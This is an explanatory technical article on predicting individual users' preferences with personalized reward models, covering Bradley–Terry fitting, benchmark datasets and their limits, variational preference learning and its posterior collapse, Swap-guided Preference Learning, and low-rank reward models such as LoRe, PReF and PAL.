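# Written summaries, in-context examples and learned user vectors for predicting individual preferences

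## Predicting which reply a particular person will prefer

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies to estimate how much people would like them. AI developers collect human judgments of replies, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can also rank several candidate replies when the chatbot answers. Developers usually pool many people's judgments to fit one shared reward model, which gives a reply the same score regardless of who asked for it.

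People differ in what they want from a reply. A personalized reward model accounts for this by scoring replies partly according to the user, whose preferences it infers from a handful of earlier choices. The model can receive those choices as a short written summary, as raw examples in its input, or as a learned list of numbers. The baseline for all three methods is a shared reward model, which gives a reply the same score for every user.

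### From choices to scores

The raw material is the comparison: a prompt, two replies, and a record of which one the user preferred. A comparison contains no scores, so fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. Then

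P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as scores of 50 and 0.

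Training adjusts the scoring function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen reply scores much higher and large when the model scores the rejected reply higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this penalty at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and personalization researchers still use the comparisons they collected.

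### One user, four choices

Suppose, as a running example, that replies differ only in brevity and use of sources, each measured in an arbitrary unit. A user makes four choices, each written as the chosen reply's values minus the rejected reply's.

| Choice | Brevity | Sources | The chosen reply was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | briefer, equally well sourced |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | briefer and better sourced |
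| 3 | 0 | 1 | equally brief, better sourced |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | briefer, but less well sourced |

The user likes both qualities, and choice 4 suggests that brevity counts for more.

Suppose a second user sees the same four pairs and always picks the other reply. A shared reward model must assign each pair the same gap d for both users. Their combined penalty on each pair is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0, where the model predicts 50% for each reply. Any other gap makes the model right about one user and wrong about the other, so it predicts half of their choices correctly regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

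If 70% of users agree with the first user and 30% with the second, the fitted model favours the majority's reply on every such pair. It is 70% accurate overall but wrong every time for the minority. In simulated tests, Poddar and colleagues found that the shared model learned the majority's preferences.

Users also agree on many pairs, and a shared model loses nothing on those. If two equally large groups disagree on a fraction c of the pairs, the best possible shared model is right a fraction 1 − c/2 of the time. That is 50% if the groups disagree on every pair and 90% if they disagree on a fifth of them. The possible gain from personalization therefore depends heavily on how often users disagree about the test pairs.

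The remedy is to let the score depend on a representation of the user, z:

P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A | z) − r(x, B | z)).

The model can give the same pair opposite gaps for two different values of z. Most methods work out z from the user's context comparisons, which are earlier choices that the method may look at and that are kept separate from the choices used to test it. An account number would be the simplest z, but Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* that privacy often keeps such identifiers out of the data, and that a model that has memorized known users has little information about a new one.

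For the user above, a written summary might read "Prefers short replies and likes sources, but will give up a source for brevity." With in-context examples, the model would receive the full text of all four comparisons and would have to find the pattern while scoring a new reply. A user vector might be the pair of weights (2, 1), which makes a reply's score twice its brevity plus its use of sources. The chosen replies then outscore the rejected ones by 2, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the model gives the four choices probabilities of 88%, 95%, 73% and 73%.

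Four choices do not determine the weights. Take a fifth pair in which one reply is a unit longer than the other but two units better sourced. The weights (2, 1) give the longer reply a 50% chance of being preferred, (3, 1) give it 27% and (3, 2) give it 73%, yet all three sets rank the first four pairs correctly. The summary does not determine the weights either.

Real data are harder still, because nobody labels the replies for brevity and sourcing. A person who picked the shorter reply may have picked it for its opinion or tone. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. There are also few choices per person to learn from.

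### The people and pairs in the tests

Much of the evidence on real users comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that mattered to their values, and two on a controversial topic. Up to four models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two replies from the model whose opening reply they had rated highest, and these two replies were more alike than the opening ones. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which removes much of the variation in length that the running example relies on. The sample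 leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

PRISM contains ratings, so researchers have to convert them into comparisons. Ryan and colleagues took every pair of replies within a turn and dropped pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart, so four opening replies can yield six comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, kept 1,286 participants, who had fewer than four training comparisons each on average, while Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 participants. Because of these differences, accuracies on PRISM are not directly comparable across papers. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that the collection prevented overlap between users and prompts. No two people judged the same pair, so researchers cannot measure how often they would have disagreed.

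Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 30,000 votes from the site's first month. Visitors choose their own questions and are not paid, so these votes are probably the closest data here to ordinary use. However, the released data average only about two and a half conversations per user (about 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users), and PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues filtered from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeps only 131 Arena users. Visitors can also vote "tie" or "both bad", as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) records, and neither vote gives a preferred reply to predict.

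The Reddit TL;DR data, by contrast, contain very many choices from each of a few people. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons plus more from their evaluations. Personalization researchers treat each labeler as a user. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 labelers who made at least 50 judgments, with an average of about 4,000 each.

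These judgments may reflect little personal taste. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, trained the labelers to agree with the researchers' own judgments, and let the weakest performers go. Labelers still agreed with one another only 72% of the time, but random mistakes could explain this. If everyone applied the same standard and made random mistakes on 17% of pairs, two labelers would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), and each would match the standard on 83% of pairs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found that the five busiest labelers match the majority's choice 81–87% of the time, about what such mistakes would produce. They conclude that the data offer limited potential for personalization. Even so, TL;DR and PRISM remain common tests, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases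 for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses both.

In the remaining datasets, researchers made up the users. Poddar and colleagues built Pets around two types of user who rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. The two types agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about the middle two, and a harder version keeps only the pairs on which they disagree. Nam and colleagues use a simpler population, half of whom prefer dogs and half cats. For their other datasets, Poddar and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of replies with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In UltraFeedback-P2, one type of user always picks the more helpful reply and the other always picks the more honest one. UltraFeedback-P4 has four types, one per attribute. In both, they removed the pairs on which all types agree, which by design puts a model shared by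 all users at a disadvantage.

Constructed users can show whether a method recovers a preference that is certainly there. Because the experimenter knows each user's type, Nam and colleagues can also train an "oracle", a reward model that receives the true type in words, and use its accuracy as an approximate ceiling. A method that cannot tell dog lovers from cat lovers is unlikely to work for real people, but success is much weaker evidence, because constructed users never contradict themselves, they come in two or four types, and the experimenter decides how often they disagree. *CoPL* (2025), a paper on learning from sparse choices, adds that the UltraFeedback sets alone do not reproduce the conditions of a real service, where a great many users each leave a few judgments.

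Only data from real users can show whether personalization helps when people disagree as much as they do in practice. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own choices. Based on how consistently people answer surveys, they guess that this consistency is at most about 90%, but measuring it would require asking the same person about the same pair twice. So when a method fails to beat the shared model on PRISM, it may have missed users' preferences, or there may have been little room for improvement.

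### Accuracy and its margin of error

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred reply higher, by any margin. Random guessing gives 50%. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compute accuracy for each user and then average over users. This gives a person with ten test pairs the same weight as one with a thousand, whereas pooling all pairs would give more weight to people with more pairs.

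Researchers report results separately for seen users, whose choices were part of the training data, and unseen users, whose choices were not. Unseen users supply a few context comparisons at test time, which the model uses to adapt to each user before predicting the rest of their choices. Bose and colleagues split their PRISM participants into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. In TL;DR they have 20 of each, and every unseen labeler supplies 50 comparisons. Results for unseen users matter more to a service that gains new customers every day.

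Many of the reported differences between methods are only a few points, so the number of test pairs matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors either side. For a model that is right 60% of the time:

| Test pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
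| 500 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Ryan and colleagues report intervals of about this size. When they prompted language models to judge the pairs, the margins were about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 on the larger PRISM set.

Such margins can be too small because the formula assumes independent items, and six comparisons made from one person's ratings of four replies are not independent. Miller found that when a test's questions come in related groups, accounting for the grouping can more than triple the standard error. TL;DR is the extreme case here, with tens of thousands of test judgments but only 20 people to support a claim about unseen users. Repeating the experiment with new random splits, as Bose and colleagues do 20 times, shows how much the result depends on the split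 but adds no new people.

Comparing two models on the same pairs narrows the margin of error on the difference between them. Both tend to get the same pairs right, so part of the noise cancels when one subtracts their results pair by pair. Suppose both models are about 60% accurate on 1,000 pairs. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin on the difference is ±4.3 points. If their hits and misses have a correlation of 0.5, the paired margin is ±3.0 points. A two-point lead is smaller than both margins, and the paired margin falls to two points only at about 2,300 independent pairs.

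## Variational preference learning: a user vector inferred by an encoder

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a neural network called an encoder to compute the user vector. The encoder takes a user's context comparisons and outputs a vector in a single pass, so adapting to a new user requires no further training. Developers train the encoder and the reward model together to make the recorded choices more probable.

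### From comparisons to a vector

The model scores a new reply in five steps.

1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt, together with one of its replies, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Poddar and colleagues compute the embeddings once and keep them fixed.
2. For each context comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected replies into a code for that choice.
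3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each item in a set, merges the codes. It accepts any number of comparisons.
4. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the user vector. The mean is its best estimate, and the variance expresses how uncertain that estimate is.
5. The model draws a vector z from this distribution, attaches it to the embedding of the new reply, and passes both through another small network, which outputs the score.

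The vectors have 512 entries in the GPT-2 experiments and 1,024 in the Llama 2 experiments. Unlike the weights (2, 1) in the running example, the entries have no names, and training alone determines what they represent. Poddar and colleagues found that, on larger datasets, the encoder learned well only if each training pair appeared several times, each time with a different sample of the same user's context comparisons.

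### The training objective

For one comparison to be predicted, training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z)) + β · KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is a fixed starting distribution called the prior, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the Bradley–Terry penalty from before, except that the scores now depend on z. It rewards vectors that help predict the user's other choices.

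The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from the prior. The usual prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for every entry. If the encoder outputs means μ and standard deviations s, the divergence is

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), summed over the entries.

This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. For a two-entry vector with means (2, 1) and standard deviations of 0.5, it is about 3.1. It therefore discourages the encoder from producing extreme means or overly small standard deviations when there is little evidence about a user. It also keeps the vectors of different users in one region, so that a vector drawn from the prior resembles that of a plausible user. With β = 1, the objective is a computable bound on the probability of the choices averaged over all possible vectors, which would take too much computation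 to calculate directly.

Poddar and colleagues depart from this in their published settings, which list β as 0.0001 for Pets and 0 for the UltraFeedback datasets, so they trained their best-known language models on the prediction term alone. Without the divergence term, random variation in z generally just makes predictions worse, so the training objective favours shrinking the variance towards zero regardless of the evidence. The variance is then a poor guide to how much information the model has about a user.

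### Why scores drift apart between users

Comparisons give little information about the scale of a user's scores. When someone's choices are perfectly consistent, larger gaps between scores always fit better. Doubling the running example's weights to (4, 2) makes all four recorded choices more probable, and raises the first from 88% to 98%. Training can keep stretching the scores, so their size is weak evidence of how strongly the person feels. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced scores on vastly different scales.

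Pairwise accuracy does not suffer. The trouble starts when developers train one chatbot or robot on the scores of many users, since users with large scores can dominate. VPL's correction replaces the raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer this reply to a set of alternatives:

r′(x, y | z) = average over alternatives y′ of σ(r(x, y | z) − r(x, y′ | z)).

Every corrected score lies between 0 and 1. A reply that beats all the alternatives by 2 points gets 0.88, and one that beats them by 20 points gets almost exactly 1, so a tenfold difference in scale changes the score by only about 0.12.

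Poddar and colleagues tested the correction in simulated control tasks, using 1,000 alternatives. In a maze where users wanted the agent to reach different goals, the correction produced a higher success rate than leaving the scores alone or dividing them by their average or maximum. In a task with a robot arm, dividing by the maximum worked about as well.

### The original experiments

In the first experiments, which were control tasks, simulated users wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze, or a robot to put a box or a bowl in different locations. Agents trained on VPL's scores succeeded more often than agents trained on a shared reward model, and in the maze they succeeded almost as often as an agent that knew the user's goal. One version of the bowl task had 100 users who ranked five locations.

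In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, and did not train a chatbot on its scores. They used two very old base models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Test | Base model | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide the users | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
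| UltraFeedback-P2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P2 | Llama 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, and the Llama 2 figures come from a single run. Distributional preference learning is an earlier method that estimates how much scores vary across users without identifying any user's preferences. It did about as well as the shared model except on the divisive Pets pairs, where it reached 70.6%.

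These gains are large partly because the task was easy to personalize. The two types of user in UltraFeedback-P2 disagree on every pair, so one answer is enough in principle to identify a user's type, and VPL received eight. The answers also came from a fixed pool of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2. A real service would have to ask each new user questions from the same pool, a restriction that Poddar and colleagues acknowledge. The test users belonged to the types in the training data, so the experiments don't measure how well VPL works for people with unfamiliar tastes.

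When every user in UltraFeedback-P4 preferred the more honest reply, the shared model was 77.0% accurate and VPL was 77.2% accurate, so adding a user vector did not reduce accuracy when there was nothing to personalize. If the other three attributes are about as predictable as honesty, a model given each user's type could reach roughly 77% with four types, well above VPL's 61.5%.

Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the users' answers to the context comparisons at test time. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers were wrong, and it tolerated errors better when given more comparisons. When half the answers were flipped, they carried no information and VPL did no better than the shared model.

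### Using the variance to choose questions

Some questions are much more informative about a user than others. In the running example, three sets of weights fitted the four recorded choices. Asking whether the user prefers a reply that is both briefer and better sourced would not help choose between them, because all three predict the same answer. The fifth pair is a much better question because their predictions for it differed.

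VPL also selects questions by how informative their answers would be, but without named qualities. Poddar and colleagues sample many small batches of questions. For each batch, they run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, which takes 4 runs for two questions and 256 for eight. They then calculate the mutual information between the answers and the user vector, which is how much the answers would reduce uncertainty about the vector on average. The batch with the highest value becomes the questionnaire for all new users, so the search happens only once. In the control tasks, questionnaires chosen this way needed about half as many questions as random ones.

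*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a later system built on VPL, chooses questions for each person separately. It updates the user's distribution after every survey answer, then picks the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it is trying to predict. This avoids questions about parts of the vector that do not affect those answers. The system stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

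### When the model ignores the user vector

A reward model can learn to ignore the user vector it receives. If the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every user, the divergence term is zero and z is pure noise. The reward model then predicts best by scoring the prompt and reply alone, so it is in effect a shared reward model. This problem, called posterior collapse, was known in other models of this kind before it was reported for preference models.

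The objective itself can favour collapse. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and knowing the type raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 75%. With well-calibrated probabilities, the average prediction penalty falls by 0.13 per comparison, from 0.69 to 0.56. Telling the types apart requires a divergence of at least ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 1, the vector therefore lowers the total loss only if it helps predict at least six comparisons.

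Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this problem in federated learning, where each user's data stay on that user's device (*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*). They argue that each device has so few comparisons that the divergence term outweighs the prediction term.

A small β removes most of this penalty, yet collapse still occurs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed it with β as low as 0.0000003, which makes the divergence penalty almost zero. They attribute the collapse partly to diverse texts and noisy choices, which are hard to compress and so make the vector unreliable during training, and partly to the reward model's ability to explain many choices from the prompt and replies alone. Once the reward model stops using the vector,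 the prediction term no longer gives the encoder a useful training signal, and even a tiny divergence term can pull the encoder towards the prior. Consistent with this explanation, they found that the encoder's means and variances carried some information early in training and then drifted to the prior's values.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the entries of the user vector whose means vary noticeably between users. On their version of UltraFeedback-P4, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β they tried. On their version of UltraFeedback-P2, with β = 0.000003, about 90% of the units were active, but VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the shared model's. A vector can evidently differ between users and still contribute almost nothing to prediction. Kim and Kim did not test β = 0, the value that Poddar and colleagues list for UltraFeedback, so their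 findings do not show that the original models had collapsed, and plots in the original paper show the two user types in separate clusters.

VPL's training can also break down. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes two simulated control tasks in which the encoder began to output invalid numbers instead of means. This failure is obvious, but a collapsed model still produces sensible scores, so people can detect collapse only by comparing the model with a shared one or giving it another user's vector.

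### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim start their remedy by creating, for each user, an opposite user who made the reverse choice on every pair, like the second user in the running example. If the first user's weights are (2, 1), the opposite user's are (−2, −1). When Kim and Kim gave both sets of choices to a VPL encoder that had trained successfully on Pets, the two means were close to mirror images and the variances were nearly the same. With a collapsed encoder, the means were also the same.

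Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) adds a penalty to the encoder's training. The penalty is lowest when the means for a user and for one with the opposite preferences point in opposite directions and their variances match. An encoder whose output does not depend on who made which choice cannot minimize this penalty.

SPL also passes the sampled vector through a flow, a series of learned shifts and stretches that turns a simple bell curve into a more complicated distribution. The part of the encoder's output that reverses under swapping controls the shifts, and the part that stays the same controls the stretches.

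The last component, adaptive conditioning, changes how the reward model uses the vector. VPL concatenates the vector with the reply's embedding, whereas SPL uses it to rescale and shift each entry of the embedding, so the vector can have more influence when it carries a clear preference and less when it does not.

Kim and Kim tested the method on Pets and UltraFeedback with two Llama 3 models, averaging three training runs.

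| Test | Base model | Shared reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P2 | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P2 | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P4 | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback-P4 | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The UltraFeedback results are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, although the datasets have the same names. Kim and Kim's training sets are much larger, with 55,636 examples for P2 against about 4,000 pairs per user type in the original. Their shared model also reaches 62% on P2, compared with 50% for the shared model in the original. If the two user types are equally common and judge the same pairs, a score of 62% means that they disagree on at most about three-quarters of them. Personalization can therefore improve accuracy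 less on this data, which may explain part of VPL's poor results.

SPL's lead of about five points over VPL on P4 is well outside the margin of error for 12,084 test examples. The one-point lead on P2 is less certain, because the margin of error on a single accuracy is about ±1.2 points with 6,042 examples. However, the lead is the same for both models, and a paired comparison would be more precise.

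It is less clear which component is responsible for the improvement. Adding only the swap penalty to VPL raised accuracy on P4 from 57.0% to 57.6% with the 3B model. Removing only that penalty from the full method lowered accuracy by three points with the 3B model but by 0.1 points with the 8B model. The flow seems to matter more, and it also relies on the swapped choices. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the 3B model's accuracy stayed at 61.4% with adaptive conditioning but dropped to 58.1% without it.

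SPL still needs more than a few choices from each user. With only two to four context comparisons per user, it scored 58.1% on P4, while VPL and the shared model both scored 56.9%. The swap penalty also doesn't guarantee stable training. Xu and colleagues used it for their own encoder, but 6 of the 15 configurations in their search still collapsed.

### Does a vector lose too much?

Nam and colleagues, who include two of VPL's creators, object that compressing rich text into a vector can reduce accuracy. A person may like long answers about history, short ones about cooking and no jokes in either. A written summary can contain these preferences in plain words, while an encoder has to fit them into a fixed-length list of numbers that the reward model must learn to interpret. Nam and colleagues add that VPL can learn only from labelled pairs, and that users cannot easily read or correct a vector.

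The problem is worse on unfamiliar topics, because a user vector represents only differences that helped predict choices during training. Training on disagreements about cats and dogs does not teach an encoder to represent a taste for brevity, so developers would need new comparisons and more training to add it. A language model can already interpret "prefers short replies" without learning the concept from preference data, though it may still apply the phrase badly.

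Poddar and colleagues anticipated the objection about compression and answered that their design lost no accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, because distinguishing two or four types of user takes only one or two bits of information. Kim and Kim instead defend vectors on the grounds that they can represent preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how a robot should move.

Xu and colleagues give the most direct answer. They gave Llama 3 8B the same survey answers in two ways, either as text in the prompt or through a vector that a VPL-style encoder inferred from the answers and that steered the model. With the vector, the model predicted people's other answers 2.6 points better on the World Values Survey and almost ten points better on simulated food preferences. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the two methods did about equally well. The encoder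 used for PrimeX was trained only on the World Values Survey, so it worked on a new questionnaire without retraining. But the network that turned its vectors into changes inside the language model had to be trained on PrimeX answers.

This shows that a vector can predict preferences at least as well as the raw answers, but the conditions favored the vector. The food preferences had only two dimensions by design, and people in the World Values Survey supplied about 130 answers each, far more than most chatbot users would. Xu and colleagues also trained the steering network for the task, but only recalibrated the probabilities of the language model that read the answers in its prompt. Survey items also offer a few fixed statements to choose from, whereas two chatbot replies can differ in many ways at once.

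## Low-rank reward models: a user as weights on shared reward functions

VPL's reward model can use the user vector in any way that lowers its training error. A low-rank reward model allows only one use. It gives each reply K scores that are the same for everyone, and the user vector contains the weight that each score carries for one person:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk · φ_k(x, y).

The running example has this form, with brevity and sources as the two functions φ and (2, 1) as the weights. In a real system, developers learn the functions from all users' comparisons instead of naming them, and then fit only the K weights for each new user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls this the standard model in personalization research.

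The idea comes from recommender systems. Suppose 1,000 users each score 10,000 replies, giving a table of ten million scores. If K is 8, a table of 8,000 user weights and a table of 80,000 reply scores can together reproduce all ten million. A table that factors this way is "low-rank". A chatbot can produce endless replies, so Bose and colleagues replace the table of reply scores with a network that computes φ for any prompt and reply.

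### Fitting the weights for one user

With the functions fixed, finding a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. For each choice, let d be the chosen reply's K scores minus the rejected reply's. The fit minimizes

L(w) = −Σ log σ(w · d), summed over the user's choices.

The gradient of L is −Σ (1 − σ(w · d)) d. Gradient descent moves the weights towards each choice's d, and choices that the current weights make improbable count for more. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

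In the running example, the four differences are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1). At w = (0, 0), every choice has a probability of 50%, so one full gradient step moves the weights to 0.5 × (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). Suppose one reply in a new pair is one unit briefer and one unit less well sourced than the other, a difference of (1, −1). The gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the model gives the briefer reply a probability of about 73%.

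More steps make the model more confident:

| Weights | Total penalty on the four choices | Probability for the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.77 | 50% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.12 | 73% |
| (2, 1) | 0.80 | 73% |
| (4, 2) | 0.27 | 88% |
| (20, 10) | 0.0001 | 99.995% |

Any weights with w₁ > w₂ > 0 rank all four pairs correctly, so the choices are perfectly separable. As with VPL's scores, scaling up such weights always improves the fit, so the table could continue indefinitely, with the penalty approaching zero but never reaching a minimum. Gradient descent would keep enlarging the weights as their ratio approached 2 to 1. From only four choices, the model would come to predict with near certainty that this user always gives up a source for brevity.

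This is the normal situation for a new user. With K reward functions, some set of weights fits any K choices whose differences in reward are linearly independent, even if the person chose at random. A perfect fit to eight such choices with eight functions is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the person.

One remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior centred on zero. With β = 1, the fitted weights in the running example are about (0.88, 0.30), and the prediction for the new pair is 64%. With β = 0.1, the weights are about (2.6, 1.1), and the prediction is 83%. Both fits use the same four choices, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the prior.

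Another remedy is to require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In the running example this produces (1, 0), which gives sources no weight. If both functions were ten times as large, the same rule would produce about (0.69, 0.31). The shared functions now set the scale of the scores, so a user can't have stronger preferences than the functions allow.

A penalty that pulls a user's weights to zero also pulls the prediction for every pair to 50%, which is less accurate than a shared reward model's predictions for users with no data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this by fitting population weights and penalizing each user's deviation from them, and Cai and colleagues learn good starting weights from other users.

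### Learning the shared functions

Learning the functions is harder than fitting one user, because the weights and the functions are both unknown and the model multiplies them together. The problem is no longer convex, and many solutions are equivalent. For example, 2 × brevity + sources equals 2 × (brevity + sources) − sources. The same user therefore has weights (2, 1) when the functions are brevity and sources, but (2, −1) when the first function is replaced by the sum of the two, so the sign of a single weight can't be interpreted by itself.

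Four systems from 2025 handle this differently. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, is the simplest. It leaves an existing reward model unchanged and learns a linear map from that model's 4,096-number embedding of each reply to K scores. Each user's weights on these scores must be non-negative and sum to one. The training objective averages over each user's comparisons first, so users with many comparisons count no more than users with few.

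PReF, the system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, starts from a table with one row per user and one column per pair of replies. Each cell records which reply the user chose. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a table as the product of two thin ones, gives rough starting values for the users' weights and the shared reward functions. Gradient training then refines both, with a penalty on large weights. Starting from random values instead made accuracy vary far more between training runs, especially for new users.

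The decomposition only works if several people have judged the same pair. PRISM participants never judged the same pair, so the researchers had language models simulate the participants and produce 50 judgments per prompt. Their results on PRISM are therefore about simulated people.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of K prototype users, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the PAL-B version, a user's score is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores, so φ_k is the reward function of prototype k. The PAL-A version instead mixes the prototypes' ideal points in a learned space to get the user's ideal point, and replies closer to that point score higher. PAL-A can therefore represent a user who prefers medium-length replies to both short and long ones, whereas a weighted sum of reward functions can do so only if one of the functions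 already peaks at medium length.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the whole 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 language model, with K outputs instead of one. A user's weights on these outputs can be positive or negative. They fit a new user's weights with a limited number of gradient steps, which keeps the weights from growing indefinitely.

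| Method | Shared part | A user's weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Linear map on a fixed reward model | Non-negative, sum to one |
| PReF | Network started from a matrix factorization | Any sign, with a penalty on size |
| PAL | K prototype users | Non-negative, sum to one |
| Reward features | Fine-tuned language model with K outputs | Any sign |

### What the original experiments found

LoRe's main results compare it with a shared reward model trained on the same embeddings. One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, has more than 10,000 prompts with eight replies each, which ten existing reward models have scored. Bose and colleagues simulated users by drawing ten weights per person and ranking the replies by the weighted average of the ten scores. For unseen users, they report:

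| Test | Choices per new user | Shared reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR, 100 choices per seen user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per seen user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well because its simulated users are built as non-negative mixtures of a few reward functions. The PRISM result would be much more important, since it is a ten-point gain for real people from about four choices each. In the same test, VPL and PAL both scored below the shared model for unseen users.

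That result is probably wrong. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. After corresponding privately with LoRe's creators, they attribute the higher published numbers to a bug in the released preprocessing code. This caveat applies to all the LoRe figures above.

PReF ran the only test in this group in which people judged replies written for them. It learned its reward functions from simulated users, each of whom had two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length and formality. Then 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of replies. Each person's first 15 answers determined their weights. In the other 15 pairs, one reply was GPT-4o's default and the other was tailored to those weights. The volunteers preferred the tailored reply 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

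However, no volunteer received a reply tailored to someone else's weights. If most volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, making the same change for everybody would also have won. The experiment shows that the functions learned from simulated users carry over to real ones to some extent, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from tailoring replies to each person.

The simulated comparisons in the same paper are more favourable. With ten answers from each user, replies chosen with PReF's scores beat the original model's replies 83% of the time, against 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL. With five answers, VPL matched PReF. On PRISM, replies that followed participants' written instructions for their ideal chatbot, a kind of written summary, won 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% after five answers. A language model decided the winners, and PReF had learned from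 judgments that language models made while role-playing as PRISM participants, so the comparison may favour PReF over the participants' own words.

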